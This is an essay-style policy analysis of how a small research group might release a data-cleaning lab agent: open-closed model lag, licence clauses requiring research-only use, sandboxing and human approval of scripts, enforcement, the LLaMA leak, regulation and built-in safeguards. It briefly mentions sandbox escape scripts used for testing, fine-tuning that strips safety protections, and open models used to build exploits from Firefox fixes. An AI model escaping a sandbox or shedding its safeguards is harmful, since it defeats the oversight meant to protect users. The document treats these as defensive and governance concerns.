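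The review shows what open weights make possible, but Miller and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Their percentages also describe papers they selected for needing weights, not AI research as a whole. And the models were general ones, such as Llama 3, that few laboratories could afford to train. Quite a few could fine-tune their own data-cleaning agent, so outsiders would gain less from the six researchers' weights.

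The dispute is sharpest over cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic in the article, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change tactics within a week, as criminals can.

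Later evidence supports both. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers used the newer GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It worked for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could use the same model to learn which fixes need to reach users fastest, but only if they run it before an attacker does.

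### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a system delays other people, and the lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long the delay lasts. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up to, the average rises to six months.

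Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies that make closed models also leave some of their best ones unreleased.

The lag varies a lot with what others have to match:

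- **GPT-4's general ability:** more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML.
- **Reasoning:** four months from OpenAI's o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, in the same comparison.
- **Cybersecurity:** six to seven months in Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months in the summer.
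- **Furniture assembly from photographs:** about seven months, also from Epoch AI.

An open model can match another system's test score and still be less useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models became capable of many serious coding tasks only in 2026, with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. That is probably an exaggeration, but it suggests that a withheld system could keep its practical advantage for longer than the tests show.

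These figures are also backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. A group deciding whether to withhold something needs the second figure, which is a forecast.

The four-month average is an especially poor guide to a new design. It describes large companies chasing well-known targets, whereas a small group's design might attract no imitators for years or be copied in a weekend. Ho points out that even a company that understood a rival's method instantly would need perhaps three months to train a large model with it. If the design works on a small model, that delay shrinks to days. The average is also of little use for a design that the group has already explained in a paper, because readers can skip the hardest part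 of the work.

A reasonable guess is that a skilled group could rebuild the laboratory agent in a month. The underlying model is public and the paper will explain the fine-tuning, so the group would mostly need time to collect its own examples. People without those skills might never rebuild it. Withholding the weights would therefore do more to stop careless users than determined ones.

Delaying publication helps most when the danger is temporary. A delay of a few weeks can prevent most of the harm from an unfixed browser flaw, because the flaw disappears once users update. A four-month delay would do less to reduce the harm from a lasting ability, such as writing persuasive scams, unless someone used the time to prepare a defence.

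### What the six researchers should publish

| Item | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with the design and review results | Publish | Others can check the claims, and the misuse risk is small |
| Approval code, sandbox settings and escape script | Publish | Useful to anyone who runs an agent |
| Fine-tuned weights | Gate | Keeps a list of recipients and limits access to researchers |
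| Public demo | Don't offer | Too much review work for six people |
| Hospital scheduler | Results only | Probably high-risk, and based on staff records |

How to release the weights is the hardest choice. Gating them delays a skilled imitator by only about a month, so the group shouldn't expect it to prevent misuse, but it gives the researchers a list of people to contact when they find a fault. Checking 30 requests a year at 20 minutes each would take ten hours. Hosting the agent for vetted researchers would give the group more control, but six people on temporary contracts can't promise to run a server for long, and other laboratories need the weights to repeat the study.

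Posting the weights openly would also be defensible, because the agent can do little harm. But then the group should stop calling it research-only, since they could not know who was using it or for what.

The researchers should publish the paper and the code first, then wait a few months for other people to find mistakes before they start sending out weights. They also need to reword their notice. "A person approves every script before it leaves the sandbox" is true in their laboratory, but they can't know whether it is true anywhere else. The published version should say that the group tested the agent with a person approving every script, and that nobody has tested it without that approval.

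The decision would be different if the group had found a general method that let agents work unsupervised for much longer. The paper would then be the most dangerous item on the list, since it would help everyone and the group could never withdraw it. The group should show the method to a few outside experts before announcing the result, because the announcement alone could prompt others to look for the method.

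## Writing a licence that restricts use

The six researchers have decided to publish their paper and code, and to send the fine-tuned weights only to people who accept terms. A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so before the group attaches conditions, it needs to know what it could forbid. That differs for the paper, the code and the weights.

### What the group can control

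Copyright protects the paper's text and the program code as soon as the researchers write them. It binds everyone, so a stranger who copies the approval code without permission infringes copyright even if they never saw a licence. But it protects only the way the researchers wrote the code, so another laboratory may write its own approval screen that does the same job.

Copyright gives the group no control over the design. The US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) does not protect ideas, procedures, processes, systems or methods of operation, however an author describes them, and other countries have similar rules. Anyone may therefore follow the paper's instructions and build the agent, though they need permission to reprint the paper itself.

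Without a patent, no licence can stop a competent reader from rebuilding a published design. A patent could prevent this because it covers the invention itself and binds even people who arrive at it independently. The group would have to apply for one, in Europe before publishing the paper, and show that its method is new and not obvious. An agent that fine-tunes an existing model in a standard way would probably fail that test.

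Weights are the least settled case. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that US copyright probably doesn't protect them. Copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets the weights, and people control only the data and the method. Weights are also functional, because they tell a computer how to turn inputs into outputs, and section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes procedures from protection.

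Copyright protects compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler only translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form. This seems right for a model trained on text from the internet. The six researchers could say that they wrote their training examples by hand, but that would give them copyright in the examples, not necessarily in the weights.

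McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, also considers weights functional and outside copyright, but adds that this has not prevented exclusive control over them. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights could be protected in the EU by the database right, which rewards investment rather than creativity. On that view, even fine-tuned weights could qualify. The United States has no such right.

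| Piece | Main protection | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Copyright in the text | Everyone | Using the method |
| Code | Copyright | Everyone | Writing new code that does the same |
| Weights | Contract, and perhaps the EU database right | Mostly those who accepted terms | Use by people who never agreed |
| Design | A patent, if the group obtains one | Everyone in the countries it covers | Everything, if there is no patent |

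### Why the conditions need a contract

Even for code, copyright may not be enough to enforce a rule about human approval. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission, from covenants, which are only promises. Breaking a condition infringes copyright, while breaking a covenant is at most a breach of contract. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a term counts as a condition only if it is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying.

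MDY v. Blizzard (2010) concerned a program that played World of Warcraft while the player was away. The court treated the game's ban on such bots as a covenant, a promise enforced through contract law. A rule that a person must approve an agent's actions looks very similar, so the group should assume that it needs a contract to enforce one.

A contract requires acceptance. US courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but they are sceptical of terms behind a link that users may never have noticed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* warns that many use policies have this weakness. The six researchers can avoid it by showing the full terms on the access form and withholding the weights until the applicant agrees.

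In the United States, courts can refuse to enforce a contract that recreates copyright over something copyright law leaves free, but they disagree about when a contract does this. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), an appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, even though the buyer had signed nothing. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court saw its terms as an attempt to control copying.

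Henderson and Lemley think terms on responsible use are more likely to survive this challenge than terms that limit competition, since they govern what people do with a model, not whether people copy it. By that reasoning, the sandbox and approval conditions may be safer than a ban on commercial use, but they are much harder to define.

### What existing licences restrict

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, let people use a model for anything except a list of forbidden purposes. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that generates them. People made 308 licences with it in about 14 months, and most often chose the research-only version, ResearchRAIL. Each licence contains 10 fixed clauses, and users can add up to 15 more.

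None of the 25 clauses mentions a sandbox. The clause closest to an approval rule bans "fully automated decision-making that creates, modifies or terminates a binding, enforceable obligation". That would cover an agent that orders equipment on its own, but not one that deletes a week of measurements. An optional clause, which 14% of the licences include, forbids medical advice without "external, human validation".

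Creative Commons licences were designed mainly for creative works such as photographs and articles. The non-commercial version, CC BY-NC, lets people copy and adapt a work if they credit its author and are not primarily seeking commercial advantage or payment. Meta's research licence uses nearly the same test for non-commercial use. CC BY-NC does not limit how or where a permitted user runs a model, so Cohere, an AI company, adds a separate acceptable-use document that sets some of those limits.

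Mistral AI, a French company, introduced its non-production licence for commercial reasons. It said other firms were building high-margin products with its models, sometimes without contributing to its success or research. The licence allows testing, research, personal use and evaluation in "Non-Production Environments", and it forbids supplying the models as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Anyone who wants to do more has to ask for another licence.

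A licence term that limits a model to non-production environments keeps it out of finished products but does not require it to be isolated in a sandbox. A developer's test machine counts as non-production, yet it may have full internet access and a folder of saved passwords, and nobody has to approve what an agent does there.

Mistral AI has also used a modified MIT licence with a much more precise limit. The licence withdraws all rights to the model, including modified versions, from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. An accountant could determine whether a company is over the limit, but most conditions on a research-only system are harder to check.

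A group can also defeat its own restriction by choosing the wrong standard licence. *Current Model Cards* notes that the Apache 2.0 licence grants broad rights to use the work and lists all the conditions for passing it on, which leaves no room for a separate use policy. Alibaba has nevertheless published such a policy for its Qwen models, most of which are under the Apache licence. If the six researchers labelled their weights "Apache 2.0" and wrote "research only" in the documentation, a company could reasonably rely on the licence.

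### How common restrictions are

*License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a count by the software analyst firm RedMonk from about April 2026, found that almost 70% of about 2.9 million models had no licence. Among the rest, Apache was the most common licence, with about 2.5 times as many models as MIT. The open version of RAIL came next.

More than two-thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which does not approve licences that restrict fields of use. At most about one in ten of all models therefore had another kind of licence, and many of those licences do not limit use to research. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues found RAILs on 12.1% of licensed models and open-source licences on 61.5%.

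Popular models are much more likely than others to have a licence. According to *Current Model Cards*, 85% of the 500 most downloaded models had one in January 2026, so the unlicensed majority of all models must be mostly ones that few people download. Only 21.2% of the top 500 had an acceptable-use policy.

Copyright still protects any code uploaded without a licence, so a careful company would hesitate to copy it. But if copyright doesn't cover weights, someone who downloads them without agreeing to any terms may have no restriction to break. A missing licence is most likely to deter people who worry about the law.

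### Drafting the three conditions

The planned notice said "research only, run in a sandbox, a human must approve each action". If that were a contract, the parties could dispute almost every word. The group could replace it with three clauses in the licence for the weights.

> **Research.** You may use the weights only for the study described in your access form. You may not use them for routine work or to provide a service, whether or not anyone pays.

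"Non-commercial" has some legal history, as the ProCD case shows, but it is a poor substitute for "research only". Nobody made any money when the department's administrator borrowed the agent to update an equipment inventory, so a non-commercial licence would probably have allowed it, but this clause would not.

The clause also lets a court compare the recipient's conduct with the description the recipient wrote, so the court would not need a general definition of research. This works only if the group rejects forms with vague descriptions, because an applicant who writes "evaluating AI tools" could later claim that almost anything was part of the study.

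> **Sandbox.** You may run the model only in an environment with no network connection and no original data. Before each set of runs, and after any change to the environment, you must run version 1 of our escape script. You may not start if any of the script's escape attempts succeeds. You must keep each dated result for three years.

A licensee could meet a bare requirement to use "a sandbox" with a separate folder on an ordinary laptop. The escape script, which the group is publishing anyway, makes the requirement testable, because a reviewer could ask for the dated results and run the script again.

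The script can find only the gaps it tests for, so a recipient could pass every test and comply with the licence while using an unsafe sandbox. The clause also rules out some legitimate work, such as a study of how the agent behaves with internet access. The group should be willing to give written permission for such a study if the applicant proposes other safeguards.

> **Approval.** No script the model writes may leave the environment until a named person has seen all of it and approved it. If nobody answers, the script stays inside. No person may approve more than 20 scripts a day. You must keep every approved script, with the approver's name and the times of the request and the decision.

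AI companies already have rules of this kind. In terms that Henderson and Lemley collected in 2024, Anthropic required "a qualified professional in that field" to review certain high-risk advice before anyone used it, and OpenAI had a similar rule for legal, medical and financial advice. Neither passage specified how long a review should take or what the professional had to look at, so someone who glanced at each answer for two seconds could claim to have complied.

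The group's clause ties approval to a script leaving the sandbox, so a reviewer can compare the scripts outside with the approval records. The daily limit deals with the most obvious kind of rubber-stamping. Without it, one person could approve 300 scripts in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and the licence would give no basis for calling that a breach. At five minutes each, 20 scripts take an hour and 40 minutes to review. The limit of 20 is a judgement, since nobody has measured how many scripts a person can review well in a day.

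| Clause | Evidence a court or reviewer could check | What the evidence may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Access form, study plan, list of users | Whether a side project belongs to the study |
| Sandbox | Dated results and a fresh run of the script | Whether there is a gap that the script doesn't test |
| Approval | Scripts outside the sandbox, matched with approvals | Whether the approver understood the script |

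The recipient keeps all of these records, so the licence also needs to give the group the right to audit them. Permission should end automatically after a serious breach, because the group could probably prove almost no financial loss. The group should have a lawyer check the wording against its own country's law before using it.

### Copies, descendants and strangers

If a recipient breaks the licence by posting the weights publicly, the group has a claim against that recipient, but it may have none against people who then download them without accepting any terms, unless a court decides that copyright or the database right protects weights.

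Some licences try to close this gap by making every new user a direct licensee. Mistral AI's research licence requires anyone who passes on a model to include a copy of the agreement and a notice file, and the new user receives their rights from the company rather than from the person who sent the files. This keeps the terms attached to the model as long as everyone who passes it on complies.

Copies of a model sometimes lack its licence. In December 2024, patrickvonplaten (2024) reported in *Legal issue(s)*, a public complaint on Hugging Face, that an unofficial copy of a Mistral model had no licence. He asked the uploaders either to restore the research licence and put the files behind an access form, or to take them down. They added the licence, but this depended on someone noticing the problem and on the uploaders being willing to help. Anyone who had already downloaded the unlicensed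 copy might never have seen the terms.

Models derived from a licensed model are harder to track than copies of it. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill et al., 2024) describes a supply chain in which developers fine-tune, compress, combine and distil one another's models. A derived model may inherit licence terms from several others, and its developer may not know every model it derives from.

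Licence labels are not reliable either. RedMonk notes that some models have an Apache licence although their makers trained them with Llama, whose terms do not allow that. RedMonk counted these models as Apache because it had no practical way to correct them. A company choosing a model could make the same mistake.

Commentators also disagree about whether the law itself connects a descendant model to its parent. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* treats a fine-tuned model as a derivative work of the original, which would give the original's owner some control over it. McCabe argues that weights fall outside the doctrine of derivative works. If he is right, only a contract can connect the two models, so the contract has to define "descendant" explicitly.

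The six researchers' model is also a descendant, fine-tuned from a company's model, so that company's licence determines which terms they can add. The Apache licence would let them put their own terms on a modified version. A copyleft licence would not let them add restrictions, because it requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. They should check the company's licence first, because it could make all three clauses unusable.

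For a small release, it is simplest to forbid recipients from passing on the weights. With about 30 requests a year, the group can handle each one itself. The licence should apply the same rule to any model that a recipient makes by further training, merging, compression or training on the outputs. This makes it harder for a laboratory to publish its own improved version, so the group should offer to distribute such versions through the same access form.

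### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers think nobody should write licences like this one. The free-software movement holds that users should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and change it. The Open Source Initiative follows the same principle when it refuses to approve licences that limit fields of use.

The objection is partly practical, because terms such as "harm" or "exploit" are open to many readings. Honest users may have to pay a lawyer to interpret them, and fraudsters will ignore them anyway. Use restrictions can also hinder honest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once threatened in its terms to recover costs from users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property, while researchers were testing whether its system produced infringing images. It removed the threat after they complained.

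As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term, despite clear evidence of misuse. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. But legislators are unlikely to pass a law about one laboratory's data-cleaning agent, so a small group that wants any restriction has to write its own.

Supporters reply that a licence can influence behaviour without a lawsuit. McDuff and colleagues think standard clauses could reduce confusion about what responsible use means, and they found that the wording of different licences already overlaps a good deal. They also concede that developers have very few tools for checking compliance.

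The better argument for restrictions is that they matter to companies with reputations to protect and legal departments. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's August 2026 advice to businesses, calls the licence the first legal issue to consider with many open-weight models and tells companies to confirm that it permits their intended use before they deploy a model. Stalnaker and colleagues observe that a breach can bring legal costs and bad publicity, especially for organisations large enough to attract attention, although many developers give compliance a low priority because enforcement is limited.

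This reply is persuasive for a research-only agent, because the companies most able to use the agent at scale are also the most likely to read its licence. It is much weaker for a model whose main danger is anonymous fraud or harassment. It also doesn't justify vague clauses, since a company's lawyers can't confirm that a use is permitted if they can't tell what a clause forbids.

The six researchers should therefore limit the licence for the weights to the three clauses and the few terms that support them, and leave out the long list of general prohibitions. They should publish the approval code and the escape script under an ordinary open-source licence. Restricting those files would protect nobody and might discourage another laboratory from adding an approval step to its own agent.

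## Enforcing restrictions after open publication

To enforce their licence, the six researchers have to notice a breach, identify who is responsible, prove what that person did with the model, and obtain a remedy. If they fail at any of these steps, the breach has no legal consequences.

Suppose a licensed recipient gives the weights to a friend, whose start-up uses them to clean data for paying customers. The model runs on an ordinary server and nobody approves its scripts. That breaks all three conditions in the licence (research only, sandbox and human approval).

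### Where a case can fail

**Noticing the breach.** The owner of a hosted model can see every request, but a downloaded model can run without connecting to the publisher's servers. The researchers will learn of the start-up's use only if somebody tells them or the start-up advertises which model it uses.

McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance with use restrictions "severely lacking". Open-source developers rely on automated code scans, manual reviews and reports from the community. A scan can find a program that loads a licensed model, but it doesn't usually show what people use the program for. McDuff and colleagues suggest public complaint boards, like the question-and-answer site where open-source developers already discuss licence problems.

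**Identifying the user** is easy if the start-up has a website, and much harder if the only lead is an anonymous account. The group could also trace who passed on the weights by giving each recipient a copy with a different fingerprint, a hidden response to a secret input. But a fingerprint helps only if the group can obtain the start-up's copy or send it questions, and a start-up that runs the model privately has no reason to allow either.

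People can rarely identify a model from its output alone. The use policy for Meta's Llama 4, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, bans fake reviews, but few people who spot a suspicious review could show that Llama 4 wrote it rather than another model.

**Proving the use.** A price list on the start-up's website might be enough to show that it isn't doing research. Only the start-up's own records, if it kept any, can prove whether the model ran in a sandbox and whether a person approved each script. Missing records would themselves be a breach by a recipient who had accepted the licence, but the start-up never accepted it. The group would probably have to sue first and then ask the court to order disclosure.

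The researchers can end the original recipient's licence and require that person to delete the weights. Meta's Llama 3 licence allows the same, though ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* notes that it does not specify whether users get time to correct a breach first. The researchers should specify this in their own licence. They still couldn't confirm that a recipient had deleted every copy, since they can't see files on a disconnected drive. They may have no claim against the start-up, because it is unclear whether anything but a contract protects weights.

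The chances at each step multiply. If each of the four steps independently succeeded half the time, the group would obtain a remedy for about 6% of breaches (0.5^4). Raising the chance of noticing a breach to 90% would increase that to only about 11%. Nobody knows the real figures, but they are probably much lower for a privately run model.

### What the licence audits found

Licence terms often disappear as models move from one developer to another. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1.6 million models and examined how nearly 140,000 GitHub projects used them. They traced only popular models, starting with the 9,112 that had more than 20 likes on Hugging Face. Before comparing licences, they checked that each project's Python code contained a working command to use the model, which excluded projects that only mentioned it in a comment.

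Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's licence. In nearly all of these, the project had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, while the model had a more restrictive one.

That figure depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues interpreted the licences. In 85% of the conflicts, a project with a permissive licence uses a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's. They count these as conflicts because AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include their terms, even if its own code has a different licence. But a developer can publish code under the MIT licence and leave users to download the model separately under Meta's terms, and it is debatable whether that breaches any licence.

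Without this pattern, the conflict rate would be about 5%. A European Commission compatibility table, which was not designed for AI-specific restrictions, gives 3.2% for the same stage.

Non-commercial licences are closer to a research-only condition. Only 6.7% of links from models with these licences led to a project with the same type of licence. The ten most common conflict patterns include about 12,600 links from non-commercial models, or 3.5% of all links.

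Similar changes happen when developers build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared models on Hugging Face with their descendants and found that licences mostly changed from restrictive to permissive or copyleft ones. In its ranking of licences by how far upstream they tend to appear, seven of the first eight are restrictive, mainly versions of the Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL licences.

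*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) audited 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD to check whether they included the licence text. These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the text. The audit counted it as present if a scanner found at least 90% of it.

By that standard, 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the audit. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, 7 met both requirements. Among models that had both, only 5.75% of links to applications preserved the copyright notice.

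The auditors suggest that site design may explain the difference. GitHub users normally add a licence file, while Hugging Face users usually choose a label for the documentation page. The 95.8% figure suggests that terms easily become separated from files, but it doesn't measure how many people ignore restrictions, because the audit covered no research-only licences. The six researchers should put their terms in the access form, on the documentation page and in the same folder as the weights.

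| Measurement | Result | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model-to-project links with a licence conflict | 35.5% | What people used the model for |
| Links from non-commercial models to projects with the same type of licence | 6.7% | Whether anyone made money |
| Permissively labelled models without the licence text | 95.8% | Anything about research-only terms |

None of these studies measures how often people break a research-only condition when they use a model. If a doctoral student publishes an MIT-licensed script for a non-commercial model, the first audit counts the script as a conflict, even if she uses the model only for her thesis. A company that runs the same model in its booking system and keeps its code private doesn't appear in the data. The true rate of violations could therefore be higher or lower than 35.5%.

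The researchers could measure the breach rate among their own recipients, because their licence lets them ask for records. But if they audited 10 of 30 recipients at random and found no breaches, up to six of the 30 could still be breaking the terms, at 95% confidence. Auditing all 30 would be better and, at an hour each, would take about four working days a year.

### The LLaMA leak

The best-known failure of a research-only release involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it had approved individually, under a non-commercial licence.

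A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta couldn't stop the sharing by shutting down one server. In a statement that Slashdot reproduced, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

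Meta then asked hosting sites to remove copies. Hugging Face complied, and its chief executive cautioned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Hugging Face's staff posted Meta's request on the page of one hosted copy and asked Meta and the uploader to respond publicly.

On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository containing a script that downloaded LLaMA. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of the repository's copies and claimed that all or most of them infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

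The repository's owner filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't protect the material, and GitHub restored it. Under US law, a site generally restores material after a counter-notice unless the claimant goes to court within about two weeks. To prevent this, Meta would have had to ask a judge to decide what it owned. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, found no sign that Meta took the matter further.

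In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta that LLaMA was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to prevent a leak, and how it tracked what people did with the model. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers or letting researchers run it in a sandbox Meta provided, either of which would have let the company withdraw access.

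Meta released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses but banned a list of others. By 2026 it had released Muse Glimmer under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison welcomed as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

The evidence that the leak forced Meta to abandon research-only releases is weak. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success, so the company had a business reason to loosen its terms. Meta still released Code World Model under a research-only licence in 2025.

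The takedowns may still have had some effect. Companies with lawyers had good reason to avoid the leaked weights and wait for Llama 2, and casual users had fewer places to find a copy.

The laboratory agent will attract far less interest than LLaMA did, but the risk of a leak grows with every recipient. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of ever leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 26% with 30 recipients and 60% with 90, which the group would reach in three years at 30 recipients a year.

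### Later takedowns and court cases

Meta has apparently taken action over altered Llama models as well. Techyon and AI Productivity, two technology sites, report that a small open-source project received a legal notice from a firm acting for Meta. Techyon says the project then removed its altered versions. AI Productivity adds that the legal claims are not fully public, so it is unclear whether Meta relied on copyright, the licence or something else.

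These reports are secondhand but plausible. A small project may comply with a letter because it can't afford a lawsuit, whether or not the claim would succeed. The six researchers could benefit from this too, as long as they don't claim rights they know they don't have.

By late 2026, no court seems to have enforced a research-only condition on model weights, though courts have enforced open-source licences for ordinary software. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues cite the US case Jacobsen v. Katzer, in which the court treated the terms of such a licence as enforceable copyright conditions, and Entr'Ouvert v. Orange, in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages in 2024. Both cases concerned code, so they would help the group more with its approval code than with its weights.

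### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can remove a copy of a model within days, without waiting for a court to decide who owns it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many researchers and companies distribute their work there. The site had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 and about 1.9 million two years later. Many potential users will probably never look elsewhere for a copy that has been removed from it.

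A hosting site can't remove copies that people have already downloaded or see how they use them. Removing a popular model can also draw attention to it. Hosting sites are therefore most useful in the first hours after a leak, before many people have a copy.

Takedowns can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. After source code for Claude Code leaked, GitHub removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations in response to a copyright request from Anthropic. Anthropic later narrowed the request to 96, saying the original had affected more accounts than intended.

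A research group should be especially careful in how it enforces its restrictions, since many of the people who copy its files will be other researchers. It could write to the uploader first if the only problem is a missing licence, and go straight to the hosting site if someone has posted the full weights. Hugging Face can also act under its own terms of service, so the group may not have to prove that copyright protects the weights.

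### What regulators can reach

**The EU's AI Office.** Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers that break the rules or refuse such a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

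These powers apply to providers, not to everyone who runs a model. A recall can stop all use of a hosted model. Once weights have been downloaded, the provider can take down its own copy and contact known recipients, but it can't delete the files from other people's computers. The AI Office enforces the Act, not private licences, so it would have no reason to pursue a start-up merely for breaking the group's research clause.

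Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider, but few people will. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose the model underneath the laboratory agent has 8 billion weights, and a company trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

One third of that is 2.4 × 10^23, about 50,000 times what the group's fine-tuning required. Anyone who adapts the agent for another laboratory, or for a business, will almost certainly stay below the threshold.

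Article 25 of the AI Act can apply to users directly, since it passes the provider's duties to anyone who repurposes a system already on the market or in service for a high-risk use. For example, if a hospital repurposed the data-cleaning agent to rank job applicants, the hospital would have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply in December 2027. If the group had supplied only weights and the hospital had built its own system around them, the hospital would probably be the provider even without Article 25, because it would have developed the system and put it into service.

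The group's notice also has a legal effect under Article 25. The original provider normally has to give the new one information and technical access, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The six researchers should therefore include that restriction in their notice, even though strangers may ignore it.

Article 25 doesn't make research-only terms enforceable in general. The start-up that cleans data for paying customers breaks the licence, but the article doesn't apply because the work isn't high-risk. An authority also has to find the user before it can enforce anything, so the first two steps are still necessary.

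Export controls can stop a company from supplying a model to people in other countries. The US Commerce Department was able to suspend two Anthropic models in June 2026 because Anthropic still controlled access to them. A government can't suspend access to copies that people already have, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act has the same limitation.

US export rules also generally exclude published technology and software, meaning those made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The EU's rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, contain a similar exclusion. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

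The exclusion would normally cover a paper or a set of weights that the six researchers post openly, but weights that they send only to approved recipients, who may not pass them on, might not count as published. A model that cleans measurements is unlikely to be on a control list, but the university's export office should check before the group sends the weights abroad.

### Protections built into the weights

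Because outside enforcement is limited, some developers try to make the model itself harder to misuse. McDuff and colleagues suggest that the lack of tracking tools may push them towards this. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Another is to train a finished model to resist later changes.

The evidence for filtering is encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best protections added after training, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities.

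But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An agent with internet access might therefore find what its training data left out. Filtering also has to happen before the main training run, so a group that fine-tunes another company's model can't use this method.

Protections that developers add later are less dependable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) shows that such protections can seem much more durable than they are, because small changes to a test can produce very different results. Stalnaker and colleagues also note that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety protections. A group that publishes weights should assume that some recipients will be able to remove any safeguard it has added.

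Even a perfect protection of this kind would do little to enforce a research-only condition, which restricts the purpose a model is used for. Filtering removes an ability, and cleaning measurements for a thesis takes the same ability as cleaning them for a paying customer. A model also cannot reliably detect whether it is running inside a sandbox or whether a person has read a script.

The researchers could train the agent to ask for approval before it finishes a script. That would remind careful users, but it wouldn't stop someone who decides to skip the review. They could also fine-tune the model on only one kind of measurement. That might discourage the start-up by making the agent less useful for other work, but it would also limit the agent's usefulness to other laboratories.

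### A hospital, a start-up and an anonymous user

How far the three conditions can be enforced depends mostly on who has the weights. Suppose a hospital accepted the licence, the start-up got its copy from another recipient without accepting any terms, and an anonymous user downloaded a leaked copy.

| Condition | Hospital | Start-up | Anonymous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Good | Fair | Almost none |
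| Sandbox | Fair | Poor | None |
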